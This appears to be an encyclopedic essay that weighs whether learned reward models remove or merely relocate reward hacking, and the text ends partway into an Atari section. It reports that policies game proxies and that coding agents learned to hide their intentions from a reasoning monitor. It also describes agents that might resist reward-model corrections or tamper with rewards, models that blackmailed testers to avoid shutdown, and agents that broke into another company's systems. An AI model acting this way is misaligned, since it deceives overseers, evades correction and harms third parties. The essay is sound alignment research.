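# Whether learned reward models relocate or remove reward hacking

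## What reward hacking and learned reward models are

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, the result receives a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, though strictly a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the system has seen and done so far. A robot arm's actions are motor movements, while a language model's action is its answer to a prompt.

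Designers want a model to earn the true reward, whether or not anyone can measure it, but the training algorithm receives a proxy reward, a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times an hour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the true reward minus the proxy reward the "proxy gap". A constant gap would do no harm, but when the proxy ranks two behaviors in the wrong order, training favors the worse one. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward through behavior that leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it.

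One remedy is to learn the score from human judgments instead of writing it by hand. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict which behavior people prefer, and its output serves as the proxy reward. Researchers disagree about whether this removes reward hacking or relocates it, with systems exploiting the network's errors instead.

### A hand-written reward

The standard example of a hand-written reward that failed comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on the game. Players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress through it. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and they included the game in an internal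 benchmark for racing.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

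The training algorithm had worked as intended. In *Specification gaming* (another name for reward hacking), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place the fault in the task description. They add that a better algorithm is more likely to find an intricate loophole that a worse one would have missed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, may have a correct way to judge behavior that takes too many resources to use often, or may have the right objective but poor data or too weak a model. The paper puts reward hacking in the first group, where maximizing the objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one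 rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If a designer rewards bleach use because clean offices tend to use a lot of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes and are not just the result of careless design. They described learned rewards as both a cause and a cure. Sophisticated rewards must refer to abstract concepts that neural networks will have to learn, and neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. But designers could also train a reward function ahead of time and keep it out of the agent's reach, although it would then learn nothing further once training on the task began. OpenAI likewise thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but that a neural-network reward could also contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match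 no sensible goal.

Learning the reward changes one thing in this scheme, which is that more data can improve the reward. A learned reward is an estimate that can become more accurate with more judgments, while a hand-written score stays fixed. Much of the later dispute is about how far additional judgments can improve the estimate.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

The case for learning a reward is that people can often recognize good behavior that they cannot define. In a Lego stacking task described by Krakovna and colleagues, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily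 forget one of these conditions, but a person looking at the blocks can see at once whether one is on top of the other.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had in mind tasks such as scrambling an egg, where a hand-written reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Demonstrations do not always help, since a person cannot easily show a many-jointed, non-human body how to move. Direct human scoring fails on cost: reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. So they trained a network to stand in for the human, with three processes running at the same time:

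1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behavior and shows them to a person, who says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that there is no comparing them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people typically answered in three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

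*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". People teach the reward model what to achieve, and the policy works out how. The paper states two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and the second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The second has exceptions. For example, the paper notes that checking the answer to a bare yes-or-no question may be no easier than finding it. The first assumption matters more for reward hacking, because the reward model has to be accurate enough for whatever behavior the policy eventually reaches, including behavior that no person has yet seen.

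The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Let R(A) be the reward model's total score for clip A and R(B) its total for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of choices go to A, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

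To fit the model, the algorithm minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

−[m(A) ln P(A over B) + m(B) ln P(B over A)].

Here m(A) is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B, and both m(A) and m(B) are one half for a tie. For the pair with a score difference of 2, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.12, or about 2.13, if the person chose B. The loss is therefore about seventeen times as large when this confident prediction is wrong, and the fitting procedure adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That lowers the 88% to 84% and caps every prediction at 95%, however large the score difference.

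Two properties of this loss matter for reward hacking. First, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning by itself, and a very high score is not evidence of very good behavior. Second, the loss uses only the pairs that people compared, so the score for behavior unlike anything in those pairs is an extrapolation that the data doesn't constrain. Training moves the policy toward high scores, including these extrapolated ones.

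Whether people keep comparing is an important design choice. With online feedback, as in the loop above, the second process draws on the policy's current behavior, so people can see a new exploit and their comparisons can remove its reward. If the comparisons stop while the policy keeps training, the reward model is frozen, and any error in it remains for the policy to find. Christiano and colleagues tested both arrangements, and the Atari results were the most telling.

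Developers use the same method for language models. People compare two answers to a prompt, and the reward model is usually a language model with an extra output for the score. Developers commonly reduce this score by a KL penalty, which grows as the policy being trained moves away from the starting policy.

### Measuring the pressure on the proxy

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how hard a policy has exploited its reward model. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over many answers drawn from the trained policy. The unit is the nat, and identical policies have a divergence of 0. If the trained policy gives only answers that together had 1% of the probability under the starting policy, and keeps their relative proportions, each answer has become a hundred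 times as likely and the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Optimizing against a reward model does not require retraining the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL divergence from the starting policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Four draws give 0.6 nats, a thousand give about 6, and 60,000, the most the paper tried, give about 10. The paper warns against comparing methods by this number, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same gain. Within one method, the measure works well enough to show overoptimization, the point past which the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward begins to fall.

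### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The general principle behind overoptimization is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues illustrate two of them with the length of a language model's answers.

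- Regressional: the proxy is the true reward plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise and gets less than the score promised.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the policy into regions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers were better throughout the training data and the policy goes on to write answers far longer than any in it.
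- Causal: the proxy relies on a feature that goes along with quality without producing it, as when informative answers happen to be long and the policy adds length without information.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own knows the measure and works to break its link with the designers' goal.

These effects differ a good deal in how much damage they do. Gao and colleagues work out the regressional case for a normally distributed true reward with independent, normally distributed noise. If the two have equal variance, half of any proxy gain is a gain in true reward. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the true reward keeps rising. Some other effect must therefore explain any fall in true reward, and Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in their experiments mainly to extremal effects. They did not expect adversarial effects because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to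 produce them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional error to interpolation between known points and extremal error to extrapolation beyond them. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a related distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, and a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large discrepancies between proxy and goal occur.

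### Relocating, containing, removing

A learned reward model relocates reward hacking if the old exploit stops but optimization finds a new one in the reward model's errors, in the human raters' habits, or in a judge or automatic test that has replaced the reward model. If people trained a reward model for the boat on one-second clips, they would mark down the circling, and it would stop. But they might rate a boat that raced up and down one straight stretch just as highly as one that completed the course, because no single clip could show that it never finished. Detecting this requires a measure of the true reward that was not used in training, such as finishing times. Hacking has relocated if the proxy reward rises, that measure does not, and the behavior responsible is new. A researcher who counted only laps of the lagoon would wrongly conclude that the hacking had been removed. The survey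 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) comes close to recommending such a check. It recommends that reports on reward hacking state whether the behavior persists after someone closes the loophole, and that they separate exploits of learned rewards from exploits of tests or of the computing environment.

Containing reward hacking means keeping the loss of true reward small within limits that can be stated in advance. The limit may be a number of nats, a reward model size, or a steady supply of fresh comparisons. For example, hacking is contained if a boat races properly while people keep judging new clips, even if it returns to the lagoon some time after they stop. Containment may be all a developer needs, provided the limit is known and training stays within it.

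Removal is a much stronger claim. It requires that reward hacking never occur, however long the policy trains against the proxy and however strong the optimizer is. Any finite number of experiments could miss an exploit, and one exploit is enough to refute the claim, so establishing it takes a proof or some other argument that covers untested behavior. Removal does not require a perfectly accurate reward model. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, so a reward model that exaggerates real improvements can still meet the standard if the true reward keeps rising.

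## The case that a learned reward model only relocates reward hacking

Someone can accept that human comparisons would stop the CoastRunners boat from circling and still expect training to find another way to score well without racing. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. A reward model is accurate only for behavior close to the behavior in its training data.
2. Optimization moves the policy away from that behavior.
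3. Among the behaviors the policy can reach, optimization favors the ones that the reward model overrates.

If all three hold, the policy stops exploiting a gap in a written formula and starts exploiting the errors of a neural network.

### Evidence for the premises

The best evidence that reward models fail away from their training data comes from deliberate searches for failures. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the resulting answer to another one but a judge, either a person or a strong language model, preferred the other. Over 80% of attacks succeeded.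 The overrated answers included some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle.

The premise that optimization moves the policy is true almost by definition, since training can't improve the policy's answers without changing them. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's good predictions on the answers people compared do not guarantee good predictions on the answers the trained policy produces.

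The third premise is about selection, and a little algebra shows why average accuracy gives so little protection. Let T(y) be the true reward of answer y and S(y) its score, so that e(y) = S(y) − T(y) is the amount by which the reward model overrates it. Let a be the answer with the highest score and b the answer with the highest true reward. Because S(a) is at least as large as S(b),

T(b) − T(a) ≤ e(a) − e(b).

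The loss from choosing a over b therefore depends on the reward model's errors at those two answers, not on its average error over all answers. An answer can reach the top of the ranking because its error is large, so the error at a is likely to be larger than average.

Bukharin and colleagues' results also show that the third premise is a matter of degree, because ordinary training does not find every error. In a test with a gold reward model, they produced successful attacks on nearly all of 128 prompts. When they trained a policy normally for three times as many steps as gave the best results, its answers succeeded as attacks only about 8% of the time. The attacking policy had a second reward model to guide it toward the target's mistakes, which a policy in normal training lacks.

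### A toy case

Suppose a language model has 1,000 possible answers to a prompt and is equally likely to give each one. The true rewards of 999 of them are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the reward model's scores for these are accurate to within 0.01. The remaining answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The reward model's average error is at most about 0.011. A developer who checked it on 100 random pairs of answers would have about an 82% chance of never seeing the bad one.

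Best-of-n sampling draws the bad answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If it does, it selects that answer, because no other answer scores above 0.91. The averages below exclude the small errors on the other 999 answers.

| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing, and so keeping, the bad answer | Average true reward of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.85 |
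| 100 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

An optimizer that searched all the answers would pick the bad one every time. True reward peaks at about 30 draws, while the average score keeps rising, from 0.87 at 30 draws to 0.96 at 1,000. Selection alone makes a one-in-a-thousand answer the usual one, even if the policy produces nothing new.

The toy case illustrates a more general problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much true reward best-of-n can lose when the reward model has a fixed mean squared error, ε², on the starting policy's answers. They prove that for any large enough n there are cases where the loss is at least about √(nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, if the overrated answers have a combined probability of 1/n, then n draws will include at least one of them about 63% of the time. A mean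 squared error of ε² allows the reward model to overrate each of them by √(nε²). As n grows, the errors that matter can become rarer and larger without changing the mean squared error.

How badly this goes depends on the selection rule. Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious rule, which makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. It can increase a rare answer's probability only by a limited factor. At one setting in the toy case, it would pick the bad answer about 0.5% of the time and earn an average true reward of about 0.75, even with unlimited draws. This contains the hacking, but best-of-30 does better here. Huang and colleagues also prove that every selection rule has some cases, with the same average error, in which it does worse than a policy with access to the true reward could.

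### Unfamiliar answers and misleading features

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two prevailing explanations for the reward model's errors. One is out-of-distribution error, which corresponds to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The other is that the reward model has learned to reward spurious features, which merely accompanied good answers. This corresponds to the causal form of the law.

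A spurious feature can cause the reward model to score even familiar kinds of answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues attribute padded answers to raters, who find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. They explain sycophancy in a similar way, saying that raters prefer answers that agree with them, so the policy learns to agree whether or not the user is right. To correct either error, the developer would need comparisons in which the short answer, or the one that disagrees, is clearly better, rather than more comparisons of the same kind.

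Rafailov and colleagues tested whether reward hacking requires a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip that network and train the policy to favor preferred answers over rejected ones more than the starting policy did. The policy then acts as its own implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used three such methods, at seven strengths of KL constraint, to train language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, though the largest models were affected least. Under the loosest constraints, quality peaked after only a quarter of the data.

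A small example in the same paper shows how this can happen. There are three possible answers, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each once. DPO's loss reaches its minimum both when the policy gives each of those two answers half the time and when it always gives the third, which nobody has judged. The comparisons are not enough to determine which policy is better.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, which DPO is known to exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but quality still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. This is roughly what the relocation view predicts when developers close one loophole, but the evidence is weak because win rates judged by GPT-4 cannot show which new behavior, if any, replaced padding.

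### Agents that plan

The argument so far assumes that the policy finds the reward model's errors by trial and error, which leaves time for online feedback to correct them. Some alignment researchers have proposed a version of the argument in which this correction comes too late.

The case starts from generous assumptions. A perfect judgment of any outcome is available but impractical to use at every step, so developers train a reward model on a sample of such judgments and keep updating it. The agent aims to maximize the reward model's score, and it can plan by predicting the likely results of a sequence of actions it has never taken. It could then search its predictions for an outcome that the reward model greatly overrates and go straight to it. People would see the exploit only when the agent carried it out. If the damage was irreversible, new judgments would not undo it. The agent might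 also predict that people would update the reward model. Since an update would usually lower the agent's score by the current standard, the agent would then have a reason to prevent it.

A search for the outcomes that a learned reward model scores highest could find very strange ones. When researchers adjust an image to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog, the result generally doesn't look like a dog. Odd inputs vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and a network that fits its training data may well score some odd input above every real example.

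The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent aims at the score. A policy that only repeats previously rewarded behavior can exploit an error only after finding it by chance, which gives online feedback time to correct the reward model. The argument also assumes that the reward model's highest-scoring outcomes are bad, but a sufficiently robust reward model might overrate only outcomes that people would still like. Developers could also penalize outcomes unlike anything in the training data, but the detector of unfamiliar outcomes would then have to withstand the agent's search for errors, and the penalty would discourage useful novelty as well as exploits.

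### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest version, their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three forces acting together. The first is objective compression, which reduces everything people want from an answer, including truthfulness, tone and safety, to a single number. Many different answers must then share a score, and a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same one.

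The second force, optimization amplification, pushes the policy toward whichever of these equally scored answers is easier to produce. If fabricating an argument is easier than proving the theorem, training does not favor the proof. This differs from out-of-distribution error because the fabricated argument may closely resemble answers the evaluator has already seen. The hypothesis also covers language-model judges and automatic tests, because they too reduce the task to a score.

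The hypothesis predicts relocation most directly through its third force, co-adaptation. Developers repair the evaluator and the policy then trains against the repaired version, which Wang and colleagues argue can "redirect or conceal" the pressure to exploit it. Their clearest example is Baker and colleagues' experiment on coding agents. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that saw only their actions. But once training rewarded agents for satisfying the monitor, they could learn to keep hacking while leaving their intentions out of the written reasoning.

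Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of this compression, which is a stronger claim than the hypothesis supports. Compression does no harm if answers with the same score are equally good, or if the worse ones are harder to produce. The hypothesis can't be used to predict how often either condition holds, so it is more useful for finding where exploits may appear than for forecasting how much damage they will do.

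### What the view predicts, and what would refute it

On this view, a policy trained for long enough against a frozen reward model should find exploits in it. If one exploit is fixed, the policy should find another, and a better reward model should delay the decline in true reward without preventing it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons should also be a poor guide to how well a reward model holds up under optimization. Rafailov and colleagues found something close to this. Among models of the same size, those whose implicit rewards predicted human choices more accurately did not write noticeably better summaries.

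The three premises imply that some error remains and that optimization tends toward it, but they don't establish how bad the new exploit will be. A policy that moves from driving in circles to writing slightly padded answers has relocated its hacking, but most developers would welcome the change. Anyone who claims that learning the reward achieves nothing useful also needs evidence about the size of the loss.

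A reward model that withstood every attempt to exploit it would count against the relocation view, and Bukharin and colleagues came closest to producing one. They added about 1,000 of their successful attacks to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps against the new reward models as against conventional ones without visible reward hacking. A defender of the relocation view can reply that only one kind of attack failed, and that a longer run or a different search might still succeed.

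That reply is fair once, but if proponents can always give it, no experiment can count against their view. To make the view testable, they have to specify an optimizer, an amount of training and an independent measure of true reward, and predict that true reward will decline within those limits. Repeated failures to find such a decline, with stronger optimizers and new kinds of attack, would undermine the view as a claim about practice. The stronger claim that some exploit must always exist is mathematical, and its truth depends on which policies are possible and how the proxy and the true reward rank them.

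## The case that reward hacking can be removed or contained

Defenders of learned reward models make two claims. The stronger is that better data and modeling can remove reward hacking by producing a reward model good enough to leave the policy nothing to exploit. The weaker is that some errors will remain, but a policy can be usefully trained without ever exploiting them.

### Removing it by improving the reward model

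Leike and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2018, when they wrote that exploits of a reward model's mistakes are "in principle solvable by improving the reward model". They first show that a reward function with no exploits exists. Such a function could give the agent a reward every few steps if its history so far, meaning the record of what it saw and did, shows it behaving as its user wants, and no reward otherwise. As long as the agent can keep behaving this way, it gets the most reward by doing so. For a language model, the equivalent is a score of 1 for every acceptable answer and 0 for every other.

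With unlimited data of the right kind and enough capacity, a network could learn this function, if necessary by storing the correct score for every case. Nobody could collect that much data, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers that are 100 fragments long. The claim therefore depends on how well a reward model generalizes from the few answers that people have judged.

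Leike and colleagues were hopeful that a system could learn what people want, because most people learn to understand what others want and neural networks had already learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also thought that a system capable of broad real-world work might already have learned concepts like fairness and cooperation, in which case people would need to give far less feedback to convey what they want.

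They didn't claim to have shown that any of this works. They wrote that whether developers can overcome the problem in practice was "arguably one of the biggest open questions and possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach. The successes they could cite came from simple grid worlds, Atari games and motor control tasks.

Some errors may come from the design of the network rather than a shortage of labels. Leike and colleagues note that many networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the predicted reward tends toward plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme. A different architecture might avoid this. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) also blame the standard design. They argue that it makes spurious correlations easy to exploit because it gives each answer a single score with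 no measure of uncertainty and relies on internal features that are hard to inspect. They propose a Bayesian reward model instead.

### Gaming and tampering

The stronger claim covers only part of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, where the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives bad behavior a high score, from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The CoastRunners boat was gaming its reward. It would have been tampering if it had overwritten its score in the computer's memory. In Super Mario World, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and could in theory set the score directly. Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived.

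A better reward model could fix gaming, which exploits errors in the score, but it would not generally fix tampering. If an agent overwrites the score, the accuracy of the original score no longer matters, and if it corrupts the human feedback, the reward model learns the wrong thing. To prevent tampering, developers would have to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback.

Leike and colleagues describe one way a reward model can help. An agent that plans ahead can use its current reward model to evaluate each possible future. It then has no incentive to overwrite its score, because the current model does not reward a larger number in memory. The agent could still have a reason to resist corrections to that model.

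### Keeping the errors out of reach

Even a reward for winning at Go can be exploited in principle, because a computer has to record who won and someone could hack it. But a system that learns by playing ordinary games is very unlikely to find that exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) uses this example to show that an exploit can exist and still be effectively unreachable. It concedes that patching a reward function is doomed against unlimited optimization, but adds that "the limit may be very far away".

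Useful training may stop well short of that limit. In the toy case with 1,000 answers, a developer who stopped at 30 draws would get most of the available benefit with little risk of picking the bad answer. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models postpone the decline. Leike and colleagues thought complete trust in a system was unnecessary and aimed for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

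This defense weakens as optimization becomes stronger. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* compares it to a container of water under rising pressure, which will eventually leak. The paper also points out that a policy can get as many scores from the reward model as its developer will pay to compute, while the reward model learns about the true reward only from a limited supply of human judgments. Developers could train the two against each other to strengthen both, but someone would still have to decide whether an ambiguous answer was a hack.

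One possible reply is that the reward model learns much more from each human judgment than the policy learns from each score. The essay takes this possibility seriously but predicts that using a learned reward model will probably work in the short term and fail in the long term.

### Correcting the reward model with new labels

A learned reward may also be easier to repair than a hand-written one. With a hand-written reward, a designer who wants to stop the boat from circling has to write a new rule, such as points for passing waypoints along the course, and check that it creates no new loophole. With a learned reward, people only have to mark the circling down when they see it.

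Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend this argument to agents that learn from long streams of real-world interaction. In their proposal, a neural network computes the reward from measurements of the world and from the agent's interactions with its user. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network is then adjusted using the user's reports of how satisfied they are. Silver and Sutton argue that developers can often correct a misaligned reward this way, by trial and error, much as people change the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming those goals. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

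Steven Byrnes (2025), a firm critic of the proposal, accepts part of the argument. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he calls changing the reward and retraining "a great approach for today". In the comments, he says he expects AI companies to correct the lying and cheating of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 without new ideas. He also points out that when an agent keeps learning, an unfamiliar situation usually becomes familiar once the agent has been in it. The exceptions he gives are irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. His main objection is about future agents that can foresee a correction and plan around it.

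*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* gives another reason to expect progress. Reward hacking already happens in current systems, so researchers should get better feedback on attempted fixes than they do for many other alignment problems. But the post also predicts that reward hacking will become more common as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

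In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether new labels can repair a reward model. They trained a language model to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and estimated the true quality of its replies with a separate benchmark. The benchmark score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 after 200 training steps, while the reward model's score kept rising. By then about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

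To repair the reward model, they added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the worse reply showed at least one of the bad habits they had found, and the better reply showed none. They then trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy. Again, the benchmark score rose and then fell, and the exploits they found were mostly different from the earlier ones.

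This is good evidence of relocation, but it tests only one round of repairs. The new reward model stayed frozen while the policy trained against it, and its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, barely above the old model's 78.5%. Bukharin and colleagues had more success when they retrained their reward model on deliberate attacks.

Baldo and colleagues had better results when they corrected the reward during training. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent answers every five training steps, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one new penalty to a list. A second language model checks every answer against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

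| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In the creative-writing run without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties kept quality higher for longer, so they contained reward hacking without removing it. The most common bad habits persisted at low rates, and the method can't penalize a habit until it appears in the policy's answers. Because the corrections came from a language model, the experiment is stronger evidence for frequent correction than for human labels.

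### The comparison with hand-written rewards

The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without a learned reward model. A defender of learned reward models can therefore argue that they should be compared with whatever reward the designer would otherwise have used, and that a reward model with some exploits may still be the better choice.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* makes a similar point about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay blames a crude automatic check that tested only whether the agents had the right answer. At least one task was missing files it required, so the agents could score on it only by cheating. The essay argues that even a language model, if asked, would have classed breaking into another company's systems as wrong. The knowledge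 needed to penalize the behavior was therefore available, but the training system didn't use it.

Baldo and colleagues note, however, that rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct answers in mathematics, allow much longer optimization than reward models trained on preferences. They see the advantage of learned rewards in tasks like counseling and fiction, where no program can check quality. The usual alternative for these tasks is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies, but a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

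### Recent evidence from deployed models

Jan Leike, who led the 2018 paper, has become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that simple interventions have worked well on models from Anthropic, his current employer. Earlier models from several companies would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with new training examples, new reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for its reward models, and such behavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. For research tasks that are hard to measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimizing against it and refining it until it is "sufficiently hard to hack". This is the weaker claim, since it requires only that exploits be hard enough to find.

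Leike's evidence bears only indirectly on reward models because it concerns blackmail rather than reward hacking. Anthropic also made three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the reward-model data contributed. Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what current models do. He considers the problem unsolved for models whose actions people can no longer follow.

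*Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* is more confident, describing the amount of reward hacking so far as "way less than I would have expected" and saying that every release seems to reduce it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* says instead that reward hacking has become worse and more sophisticated with scale. Both claims are general impressions, and a drop in visible hacking might also mean that models have learned to hide it, as the coding agents did in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

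### Where the two views disagree

If reward hacking can be removed, repeated repairs should leave fewer and less serious exploits until a determined search finds none, and true reward should not fall no matter how long the policy trains. If it can only be contained, true reward should fall only after the policy has learned most of what its developers wanted, and better reward models or fresh labels should be able to delay the fall further.

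A decline under very heavy optimization would therefore refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one. The weaker claim would be in doubt if the decline began before training had achieved much, or if delaying it took more labels than developers could afford. Leike and colleagues raised the second possibility themselves. They suggested training agents to search for a reward model's weaknesses and having people label what the agents found, but warned that this might require too much data even if it worked.

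The two views differ on these points:

| Point in dispute | Relocation view | Removal or containment view |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the reward model during training | New exploits replace the old ones. | Exploits stay small or brief while new labels arrive. The known failures involve frozen reward models. |
| Larger reward models and more data | True reward falls later, but it still falls. | The fall moves beyond the amount of training that developers need. |
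| Whether an exploit must exist | Some policy can exploit any realistic proxy. | Training may never reach that policy. |
| Penalties for moving far from the starting policy | They slow the policy's progress toward exploits and toward better answers alike. | Most of the improvement comes before the exploits are within reach. |
| Combining several reward models | The models share errors, and the policy finds them. | Their errors differ enough for one model to catch another's. |
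| Human raters | The policy learns to exploit their mistakes. | People can judge well enough, if necessary with AI assistance. |
| Language-model judges and automatic tests | They give the policy a new target. | They catch exploits that a simpler reward would miss. |
| More capable agents | They find rarer exploits and may plan around corrections. | They understand better what people want, so they need less feedback. |

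## Atari experiments with frozen and updated reward models

Atari games are convenient for testing whether updating a reward model stops reward hacking, because every game keeps a score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train the agent on a reward model instead, and then use the score to measure true reward. They can also use the score to simulate a rater who always prefers the clip in which the agent scored more. A simulated rater can answer thousands of comparisons with little time or expense, so most of the results below come from simulated raters rather than people.

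### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues normally collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest while the policy learned. In the Atari games, they fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels, so that judgments of recent play would carry enough weight. To test whether the later labels mattered, they trained other agents on comparisons collected only at the beginning. These agents had 5,000 simulated labels, compared with 5,500 for the normal method. The results are averages of three runs.

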